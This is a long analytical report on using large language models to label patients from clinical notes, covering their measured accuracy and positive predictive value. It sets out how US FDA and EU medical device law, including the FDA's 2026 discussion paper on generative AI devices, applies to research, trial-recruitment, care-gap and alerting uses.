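*Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* compared an LLM's labels with a physician's for 404 possible signs and symptoms in each of 303 hospital admission notes. The LLM's sensitivity was 69.7% and its positive predictive value (PPV) was 68.4%. When the researchers judged one physician's labels against another's, the PPV was only 76.6%, so doctors may also disagree about some of the LLM's apparent errors. The LLM's overall accuracy was 99.3%, but a program that always answered "no" would have been about 99% accurate, because most patients had only a few of the 404 signs and symptoms.

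Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 models on 380 notes from two American hospitals. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 66.7% of the conditions that human readers had marked as present, with a PPV of 78.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found 75.6%, with a PPV of 69.7%. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. Results varied widely between conditions. One very small model found all the conditions marked as present, apparently by answering "yes" to almost everything, and its PPV was 15.1%.

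A good result can also depend on how researchers choose the sample they check. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* used an LLM to find patients with dementia or certain other conditions and exclude their brain scans. The LLM screened 210,761 clinical summaries in two steps. In a check of 100 summaries, its sensitivity was 96% and its PPV was 86%.

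However, the LLM had labelled half of those 100 summaries positive, although positives were rare overall. Only 25 came from the roughly 193,000 that it had rejected in the first step, and reviewers thought it had wrongly rejected two of them. If that rate applied to the whole group, the LLM would have missed about 15,000 summaries, more than it found. A sample of 25 is too small to establish either that estimate or a sensitivity of 96%.

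The type of error matters too. Of 29 errors in the Rett system, 48% were disagreements about how much evidence a label needed, and 41% put a finding in the period next to the correct one. Errors about the period matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether a symptom began before or after the drug, but hardly matter to one who only wants to know whether the patient ever had it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

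Suppose the patient flagger has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it searches 10,000 patients' records for a disease that 2% of them have.

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged patients, or about 27%, have the disease. The flagger is wrong about just 5% of the patients without the disease, but there are 49 times as many of them as patients with it. The general formula is:

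PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The positive predictive value (PPV) here is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 29%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 65%.

Researchers can sometimes tolerate these errors because they draw conclusions about groups. If they want to estimate how common the disease is and they know the flagger's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the raw result of 6.7% to the true figure of 2%: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02. They can also have clinicians check the flagged charts before the analysis.

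Uncorrected errors can still seriously distort a study's results. Suppose the disease doubles a patient's risk of stroke from 10% to 20%. Most of the flagged patients don't have the disease, so the flagged group's risk would be only about 1.3 times that of the others. The distortion is harder to predict if the software makes more mistakes with some kinds of patients than with others. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* warns that high accuracy on individual notes does not guarantee an unbiased cohort.

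When the flags are used in care, a patient flagged by mistake may have unnecessary tests or worry about a disease they don't have. Correcting the overall total doesn't help that patient. The 20 patients the flagger missed may also be worse off if their doctors take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

Checking flags also takes time. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested two simple ways of finding missed diagnoses in hospital records. One selected patients who came back to the emergency department and were admitted within 72 hours, and the other selected patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care. Only 11.0% of cases in the first group and 18.6% in the second involved a missed opportunity for diagnosis. Physicians took a median of five minutes to review each case. At that pace, reviewing the flagger's 670 patients would take about 56 hours.

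A PPV of 27% can still be acceptable in care if the disease is serious and the next step is a cheap, safe blood test, but it would be much harder to justify if the next step were a biopsy.

### The same label in five uses

The table shows the likely status of the labelling software in five uses, assuming that it works only from text.

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort research | Not a device | Not a device |
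| Evidence for a drug application | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Trial recruitment | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Care-gap list | Not a device, if clinicians can review the basis | Probably a device |
| Alert about undiagnosed disease | Depends on the wording and urgency | Device |

In the United States, the research phenotyper doesn't meet the basic definition of a device, because its maker doesn't intend it to diagnose or treat the patients it labels, and their clinicians never see the labels. It therefore doesn't need any of the exclusions that Congress made for software.

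In the EU, the research phenotyper is not a device because it doesn't act for the benefit of individual patients. The MDCG excludes software "intended only for epidemiological studies or registers" for this reason.

Two other MDCG examples show where the boundary lies. One is software that tracks a laboratory's test volumes, turnaround times and pending tests so that managers can improve its operations. It isn't a device, because it doesn't act for individual patients. The other is software that gives each patient a risk score that triggers care intended to reduce transfers to intensive care, readmissions and length of stay. It is a device, even though a hospital might buy either product to run more efficiently.

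*SHREC* notes that researchers' definitions of conditions have also supported trial recruitment, clinical decision support and hospital quality reporting. A maker that advertises its phenotyper for all of these uses can't rely on the example of epidemiological software, because the word "only" limits that example.

### Evidence about drugs

When a drug company uses labels from patient records in an application, the FDA assesses the labels as part of the evidence about the drug. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024) covers studies that use health records or insurance claims to support a decision about a drug's safety or effectiveness.

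The FDA wants companies to submit the study protocol and statistical analysis plan before they carry out the study. The protocol should define each condition in medical terms and in terms of the data the researchers will use to identify it. The company should also explain how it validated these definitions and be able to trace each piece of data to its source. This tracing is easier if the LLM quotes the note it based each label on.

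The FDA also warns that records show only the care that a particular system captured. If a patient had a heart attack and went to a hospital outside the system, the LLM may correctly find no heart attack in the notes and still mislabel the patient.

For AI that extracts data from text, *Real-World Data* recommends that the protocol include the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the source of the data used to build it, the results of its validation, and whether experts supervised its development. As with the AI Act's rules on data, a company that uses another developer's LLM may be unable to supply all of this. The final version also recommends quantitative methods for analysing wrongly labelled patients, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records* (Al-Faruque, 2024).

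The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) addresses AI more directly. It describes a seven-step process for showing that a model's output is credible enough for a particular job, which the FDA calls its "context of use". The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role and assesses the risk. It then plans tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

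The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If an LLM alone decides which patients in a drug safety study had a heart attack, the risk is high. If it only picks charts for physicians to read, it has less influence, but it could still bias the study by missing patients. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the FDA is also concerned about variability in training data.

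The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described this guidance as a draft in June 2026. A month later, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Drug companies are submitting more studies that combine AI with evidence from routine care, according to *DIA*, RAPS's report on a conference panel of FDA officials.

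In the EU, a phenotyper used only for a drug study should be outside the MDR for the same reason as one used for other research, although the MDCG doesn't mention drug applications. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates the evidence for many new drugs, released ten shared principles for AI that generates evidence about drugs (FDA, 2026). The FDA describes them as a foundation for good practice, so companies still lack detailed joint requirements.

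A phenotyper's status could change after the drug is approved. If the manufacturer told doctors to use the software to decide who should receive the drug, the software would guide treatment.

### Recruiting patients for trials

UT Health San Antonio adapted an LLM system called TrialGPT to find patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. *Translating evidence into practice* compared the system's results with experts' decisions on 149 cases. The system found 81.8% of the eligible patients, compared with 36.4% for manual screening, and 75.0% of the patients it flagged were eligible. These percentages imply that only 11 cases were eligible, of which the system found nine and manual screening four. The improvement is promising, but it would have changed substantially if the results for a couple of those patients had been different.

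If research staff receive the list and then check each patient themselves, the software's purpose is to recruit patients for a trial, which is probably not a medical purpose in either legal system. However, neither the FDA's guidance on decision support nor the MDCG's guidance gives recruitment as an example. An FDA official quoted by RAPS listed selecting trial patients among the common uses of AI in drug development, which suggests that the agency sees it mainly as a matter for drug regulation.

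Recruitment is closer to care when the treating doctor receives the result. Telling the doctor that a patient with advanced cancer qualifies for a trial may amount to suggesting a treatment. In January 2026 the FDA added a similar example to its list of software that can fall outside the definition of a device. The software tells a clinician that a patient is in the FDA-approved population for a chemotherapy drug, based on information such as the diagnosis and a biopsy result confirmed by a pathologist. It isn't a device if the clinician can independently review the basis for the match.

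This example doesn't fully cover trials, because an experimental drug has no approved labelling for the clinician to check the match against. The trial's published entry criteria might serve the same purpose. In the EU, software that matches a patient to a chemotherapy drug is probably a device even if the clinician can check everything, because it recommends treatment for an individual.

### Care-gap lists

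A care-gap list shows clinicians which patients are due for recommended care, such as a vaccination. The FDA's examples of software that can avoid device status include reminders about breast cancer screening and a blood test that measures long-term sugar control in people with diabetes. The software applies practice guidelines to medical information in the record, such as the diagnosis and the date of the last test.

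An LLM can extend such a list to patients whose diabetes appears only in the free text of their notes. If a note says "type 2 diabetes", the software finds a diagnosis someone has already made. But Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a model sometimes has to infer a diagnosis from medications or test results. If a patient takes a diabetes drug for another reason, the LLM may wrongly add her to the list, and her doctor may read the reminder as confirmation that she has diabetes.

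A maker can reduce this risk by including only diagnoses that a clinician has recorded and by showing the relevant sentence next to each reminder. This would also help the list meet the US requirement that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

The EU has no equivalent exclusion. A list of everyone whose last blood test was more than six months ago counts as a simple search only if it doesn't contribute to a medical purpose. Software that combines guidelines with a patient's data to recommend a test for monitoring their disease fits the MDCG's description of decision support software, which counts as a device. A clinic manager's list for sending out appointment letters is easier to defend as administrative, especially if a doctor has already ordered the tests.

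### Alerts about undiagnosed disease

In the EU, the patient flagger is a device because it gives information for diagnosing an individual. The MDCG also classes detection systems as devices if they provide information that "may suggest or exclude medical conditions", though its examples analyse X-rays and heart tracings. Under Rule 11, the flagger would be at least Class IIa. It could be Class IIb if it diagnosed a serious condition, or Class III if it diagnosed a critical one, such as sepsis.

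In the United States, whether software that labels patients from their records is regulated can depend on how urgently a clinician must act. The FDA treats software as a device if it analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The same applies to software that looks for possible heart attacks in written reports of heart tracings and in laboratory results. The FDA's reason in both cases is that the software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. A maker therefore can't avoid regulation just by restricting the software to text.

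At its March 2026 town hall, the FDA said that an alert can still be excluded from the definition of a device if its recommendation meets all four criteria for decision support and the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

For a disease that develops slowly, the wording of the flag matters more. A flagger that outputs "this patient has chronic kidney disease" gives a specific diagnosis, so it is a device. The FDA's exception for a single clinically appropriate answer is hard to claim when 73% of flagged patients don't have the disease.

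The maker would have a better case that the flagger is not a device if it listed several explanations or next steps, such as repeating a blood test or referring the patient to a specialist. One of the FDA's examples of non-device software does this for patients with prediabetes, based on their glucose results. The list would have to contain real alternatives, and the clinician would need to see which notes and results led to the flag. The maker also needs to tell clinicians how often the flags are wrong, because the FDA recommends describing validation study results. If the maker is still unsure, FDA staff suggest asking the agency for a formal determination.

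### From research phenotyper to patient flagger

Suppose a hospital uses the research phenotyper to find patients with kidney disease for a study. The researchers notice that many of these patients don't have the disease on their problem lists, and arrange for the software to send those patients' names to their doctors every week. The phenotyper is now a patient flagger, even though the model, the prompt and the labels haven't changed.

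A researcher who happens to see a dangerous result and telephones the patient's doctor once is acting on the information, and probably has not given the software a medical purpose. A regular feed into the record system is much stronger evidence of such a purpose. Researchers also often remove names from the notes, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. Somebody must then reconnect the labels to named patients before sending them back to clinicians, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

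Existing evidence of accuracy may not carry over to the new use. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, specificity ranged from 48% to 98% depending on the model and the prompt, so a hospital that rewrites the prompt for clinical use needs to test accuracy again. Even with the same prompt, the positive predictive value will fall if the hospital goes from labelling patients in a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, to labelling all its patients.

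Responsibility depends on who gave the software its new purpose. If the company that sells the phenotyper adds a button for sending labels to clinicians, or advertises that use, it becomes the manufacturer of the flagger. The developer of the underlying general-purpose LLM is not the manufacturer, because that developer has stated no medical purpose for the model.

If the company sells the software only for research and a hospital sets up the weekly feed itself, the hospital is probably the manufacturer in the EU, because it has made a new device by giving the software a medical purpose. The MDR also puts the manufacturer's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, but that rule doesn't quite fit here because the software wasn't a device to begin with. In the United States, the seller could also be at risk if it knows what the hospital is doing,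 since the FDA may treat that knowledge as evidence of the seller's intent.

### Hospitals that build their own tools

EU device law can apply to a hospital's flagger even if the hospital doesn't sell it. Under Article 5 of the MDR, a device that a health institution makes and uses itself counts as put into service. As the manufacturer, the hospital has to decide whether the flagger is a device.

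If the flagger is a device, the hospital can avoid the CE mark and notified body review by meeting the MDR's conditions for in-house devices. The main ones are:

- The flagger meets the MDR's general requirements for safety and performance.
- The hospital doesn't transfer it to another legal entity.
- The hospital makes and uses it under an appropriate quality management system.
- The hospital explains in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
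- The hospital publishes a declaration about the device, reviews experience from its clinical use and corrects problems.

The condition about equivalent devices could become harder to meet as companies bring certified flaggers to market. A lower price alone wouldn't satisfy it, because the test concerns patients' needs. The ban on transfers also limits cooperation. A university hospital that gives its flagger to a separately owned hospital loses the exemption, even if it charges nothing.

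US law is less clear about hospitals. A product can be a device even if nobody sells it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make devices solely for use in their own professional practice, and only those who must register have to submit a 510(k). This description fits a doctor who builds a flagger for her own patients well, but it's much less clear that it fits a hospital system that gives one to thousands of clinicians.

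Duke's cancer centre uses Scout to screen patients for research. If Duke also used it to alert clinicians to undiagnosed disease, the safest course under US law would be to design the alerts to meet the decision-support criteria. Duke then wouldn't need to rely on the exemption for practitioners.

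## What the FDA and EU bodies have said about generative models as devices

Neither US nor EU device law has a separate category for generative AI. An LLM generally has the same status as a set of hand-written rules that does the same job for the same purpose. But an LLM that counts as a device is much harder to test, because users can ask it almost anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. The FDA has been consulting on this problem since 2024. EU bodies have published much less about it, although Tandem Health already has EU certificates for two products.

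### The 2024 advisory committee

On 20 and 21 November 2024, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, for advice on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency wanted to know what companies should tell it before selling these devices, which new risks might need new controls, and how to monitor the devices once they are on sale. One question was about devices that send queries to a consumer AI service that isn't itself a medical device.

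The FDA's briefing paper for the meeting gave the example of software that summarises a patient's visit. If the software invents a diagnosis that nobody raised, it has gone from summarising the conversation to providing a diagnosis. The FDA said this makes it harder to determine the limits of a product's intended use, but it did not say that one invented diagnosis makes the software a device. Britain's MHRA has since said more clearly that an occasional invention doesn't in itself give an AI scribe a new purpose.

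The briefing paper also gives "facilitating clinical documentation" as an example of an administrative function. This is probably the signal that Covington reported in January 2026. The example helps scribe makers, but it is a passing remark in a paper that isn't guidance.

A generative product that counts as a device may not qualify for the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires substantial equivalence to an earlier device, called a predicate. The FDA thought a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a non-generative predicate, even if both had the same intended use. In that case, the company would need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

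The committee paid particular attention to monitoring after sale. According to RAPS's *Generative AI*, its chair, Ami Bhatt, said the FDA had monitored drugs and devices before but "generative AI is different". Bhatt wanted the group to start designing the infrastructure for it.

The members agreed less about who should be accountable. According to RAPS's report on the first day, some suggested the manufacturers or the health systems that use the products. Others questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought that local governance probably mattered more than national, because values are often local. A year later the committee met again to discuss mental health products, the subject of the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

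### Two measures of risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper has 30 pages and 26 questions, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and has four positions:

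- **Informational, non-directive:** the software gives information, such as a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Informational, action-directing:** it urges someone to do something, such as seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised:** it acts under a health professional's supervision.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous:** it acts alone.

Actions include prescribing a drug, starting a set of clinical orders and assigning a diagnosis, according to Crowell & Moring. An AI scribe that enters its own diagnosis in the record might therefore count as taking an action, even though it only writes text.

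The second axis is how bad the consequences would be, from limited to severe, if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on this axis, while advice about adjusting a long-acting insulin dose is high. For software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

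The first axis is a continuum. The FDA would look at the substance of an output, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an instruction less directive. It would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chatbot can begin with general information and end with instructions for the patient.

The user also matters because patients may be less able than professionals to recognise a wrong answer. Hall Render notes that the FDA also asks about tools that generalists use instead of specialists. For software that decides whether someone needs urgent care, the FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors. Sending too many people to hospital wastes resources, causes anxiety and may eventually lead people to ignore the advice.

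The table places two versions of the chart summariser on the axes. The first version is probably not a device in the United States, so its position matters only if the FDA disagrees.

| | Summary for a routine appointment | Summary for an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Condenses old notes, with links | Condenses old notes and tells the doctor which treatment to start |
| Independence | Informational, non-directive | Informational, action-directing |
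| Consequences of a wrong output | Often limited, but severe if it omits a drug allergy | Severe |

The second axis accounts for omissions better than most tests for device status. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy doesn't direct anyone to do anything, so it ranks lowest on the first axis, but the omission could be fatal. The FDA is considering placing measurements, signal processing and tests on samples higher on the second axis because users often can't check them independently. The same reasoning would apply to a summary of a long chart, though accounts of the paper don't list summaries among these functions.

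The concern with checking resembles the review criterion for decision support, as the FDA points out. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the two frameworks don't match exactly and that the FDA's paper leaves the January 2026 policy unchanged.

### Testing software as if it were a doctor

The FDA suggests a "competency-based" evaluation for LLMs, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Nobody can test an LLM on every possible question, just as medical examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient. The evaluation would start with something like a written exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then test whether the software works in realistic clinical conditions.

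Both stages would test the finished product, including its instructions, search tools and safeguards, and not just the underlying model. An LLM's high score on a medical exam would therefore be weak evidence that a chart summariser built on it is safe.

The FDA lists ten benchmarking elements in four groups. A company would use those relevant to its product's purpose and risk. The right-hand column shows how they might apply to the chart summariser.

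| Group | What the tests would cover | Possible test for the chart summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | Does it point out that two notes disagree? |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it keep doses and units correct? |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and wordings, and across patient groups | Does it report the same facts if the notes arrive in a different order? |
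| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing tool errors, pausing for human approval | Does it notice that a search of the record failed? |

Excessive caution would count as a failure too. A summariser that left out every abnormal result would stay well within its scope but be useless.

Public test sets have known weaknesses. The model may have seen the answers during training, the questions may have become too easy, or the cases may not represent real patients. The FDA also wants graders to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. It says this would apply even if the grader were an LLM, which Innolitics takes as permission to use one. But an independent AI grader may still be poor at detecting omissions, so a company would need to show that its grader can find them.

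For the second stage, clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five methods, in roughly increasing order of rigour:

1. The company runs the software on past patients' data.
2. The software runs in a working clinic, but its output doesn't affect care ("shadow deployment").
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the software's output on real cases.
5. The company carries out a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

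The FDA says that a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. Shadow deployment could show how often a chart summariser omits an allergy, but not how often automation bias would then lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, because no doctor relies on the summary.

Evaluators also need a standard for judging open-ended text. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". A summariser could pass or fail depending on which standard is used, because it might do better than the median clinician but still fall short of the panel's consensus.

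Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on FDA Law Blog, that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her more important criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain how to specify what a generative device should produce. A company can't count a summary's omissions until it has decided what the summary must contain, and Fox and colleagues showed how much the error rate depends on such decisions.

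### Monitoring and changes to the model

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring.

Reviewing samples would be especially useful for documentation tools, because clinicians may correct errors without reporting them. But delaying tests until after sale exposes patients to problems that earlier tests might have found. The change may also have less effect than it seems. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

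A device can also change when another company updates its underlying model. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through technical controls or contracts with the model's developer. Depending on the change, a maker might only have to document it in its quality system, or might need the FDA's authorisation first.

A company can avoid a new submission for each change by using a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Such a plan suits changes that the company schedules itself. It can't describe an update that the model's developer hasn't yet announced, but it could specify which benchmarks the device must pass again before the company uses the new version.

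### A confidential file on the model

Companies that build on another developer's LLM may not know enough about it to answer the FDA's questions. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential "master file", which device companies could refer to with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards, and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates.

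Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company. Filing the information wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device companies would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

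The idea's weakness is that it's voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A developer that earns little of its income from medical devices might not think the work worthwhile, although device companies could favour models with a file.

### Agents that act on the record

The FDA also asks whether agents, which can plan several steps and use other software, need extra tests or oversight because they give people fewer chances to check their work. Innolitics reports that, according to the paper, agents for documentation and outreach may not be devices.

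If the note drafter became an agent that also filed the signed note and booked the follow-up appointment the doctor had asked for, it would probably still be administrative. If it chose and ordered a blood test, it would be taking a clinical action. If the doctor had to approve the order before it went out, the agent would be "supervised" rather than "fully autonomous", but the function still wouldn't be administrative.

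### What the paper leaves open

The FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change of policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to act on the paper's ideas. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing processes, but some of the monitoring suggestions may require new powers.

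Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA also doesn't say which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each position on the two axes requires, or how the positions correspond to Classes I, II and III. Which functions are devices matters most to makers of documentation tools, since a product that isn't a device needs none of these tests.

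Formal guidance could take months or years. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. Meanwhile, the agency approved the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. Companies may again have to infer the FDA's policy from its decisions on individual products.

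### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, health care providers and device companies all responded (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants clearer criteria for placing a product on them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should first decide whether a function is a device, and shouldn't let the axes become an unofficial classification system. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in how the FDA describes a product could greatly increase the requirements, leading companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

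These requests are hard to reconcile. Objective criteria would make decisions more predictable but create the kind of boundaries the Chamber fears. The FDA's view that directiveness is a matter of degree avoids sharp boundaries but makes decisions less predictable. Worked examples, which the Chamber also requests, are probably the best compromise.

The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a later visit with one that recommends changing a medication now. The difference is real, but the first tool could still cause harm if it wrongly reassures a patient, who may then skip the visit.

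The Chamber prefers testing models on specific tasks to testing their general "competency", a word it thinks could suggest humanlike ability. It may disagree with the FDA less than it seems to, because the FDA also intends to match tests to each product's intended use.

Device makers have generally asked the FDA to use the powers it has. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in January 2025 their trade association, AdvaMed, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative products, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. Elad Walach, who heads the imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical, while Sharif Vakili, who heads the diabetes software company UpDoc, wants the FDA to lead so that companies don't face a patchwork of rules.

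Provider groups want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for the model and its updates, which a doctor can't inspect, but less so for local problems, such as a hospital connecting a summariser to only half of its record systems. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, while health care institutions should vet them and use them responsibly.

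In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. After the August paper, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. His concern is reasonable, since people use these products for health anyway, but device law is hard to apply to a product with no stated medical purpose. Consumer protection law or a new statute might suit such products better.

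Some lawyers question the comparison with doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and concern that regulators' roles could become confused. In the United States, the states license doctors, and the FDA doesn't regulate medical practice. The FDA can answer that it would borrow only the style of testing and wouldn't license anybody. If Lenz is right that the tests are ordinary verification and validation, the legal objection is weak for software that informs a doctor. It is stronger for software that diagnoses and prescribes alone, because that work otherwise requires a licence.

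### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet with generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no sign of such an authorisation.

UpDoc's diabetes software seems to contradict this. On 25 June 2026, the company announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry shows that the agency had cleared the software as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application.

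Both statements can be true, depending on how "generative device" is defined. In UpDoc's software, a clinician sets the insulin plan and a fixed algorithm calculates each dose. The LLM only handles the conversation with the patient, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. In 2024, the FDA defined a generative device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". The agency may have decided that UpDoc's LLM doesn't meet that definition, since the LLM doesn't calculate the dose.

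The FDA's published reasons don't settle the matter. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. It lists usability and software tests but no clinical studies. UpDoc's change plan allows for added languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, which the FDA groups with changes to the interface. With an LLM, adding a language could also affect whether the software understands that a patient has skipped a dose.

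UpDoc could use the 510(k) route, despite the FDA's doubts in 2024, because of its design. Its predicate, the d-Nav System, has the same intended use, and the plan for future changes requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic. This is a useful precedent for putting an LLM in front of fixed rules. It doesn't help a chart summariser much, because a summariser's product is the LLM's text.

Other companies are at an earlier stage. The FDA has given "breakthrough" designations to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. In late November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026) announced another for Harrison.ai's software, which drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority review, but doesn't allow it to sell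 the device.

A generative device can also reach patients without authorisation through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that exempts participants from premarket requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

Companies' own choices partly explain the lack of authorisations. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," so many companies are concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants.

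Tandem needed EU certificates for its scribe and Coding Assistant, whose functions a US company could probably sell without asking the FDA. The certificates therefore don't show that the EU approves generative devices more readily.

### What EU bodies have said

The MDCG has published no equivalent of the FDA's paper. Its software guidance has no example of an LLM that writes or summarises records, and its joint guidance on the AI Act doesn't cover in detail a device built on another company's general-purpose model.

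The existing EU guidance is in some ways more definite about risk than the FDA's proposal. Both use two axes, but only the MDCG's table for Rule 11 leads directly to a risk class. However, the table gives no rule for conversations that move from informing a clinician to directing one, or for classifying software whose answers vary.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models, whereas submitting a master file to the FDA would be voluntary. The EU documentation may still leave out what a device maker most needs, such as information about the model's failures on medical records.

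EU medicines regulators have said more about LLMs than the device bodies have, but they haven't addressed the use of LLMs in care. In 2024, the EMA and the heads of the national medicines agencies published principles on LLMs for regulators' own staff. In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA released principles that concern evidence about drugs.

Without specific guidance, each notified body has to decide how to test an LLM's output and which model updates need a new review. Their answers may differ, and outsiders will find them hard to compare. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and Class III devices. A hospital that buys a Class IIa scribe can therefore see that it has a certificate, but may have to ask the manufacturer how often the scribe leaves something out.
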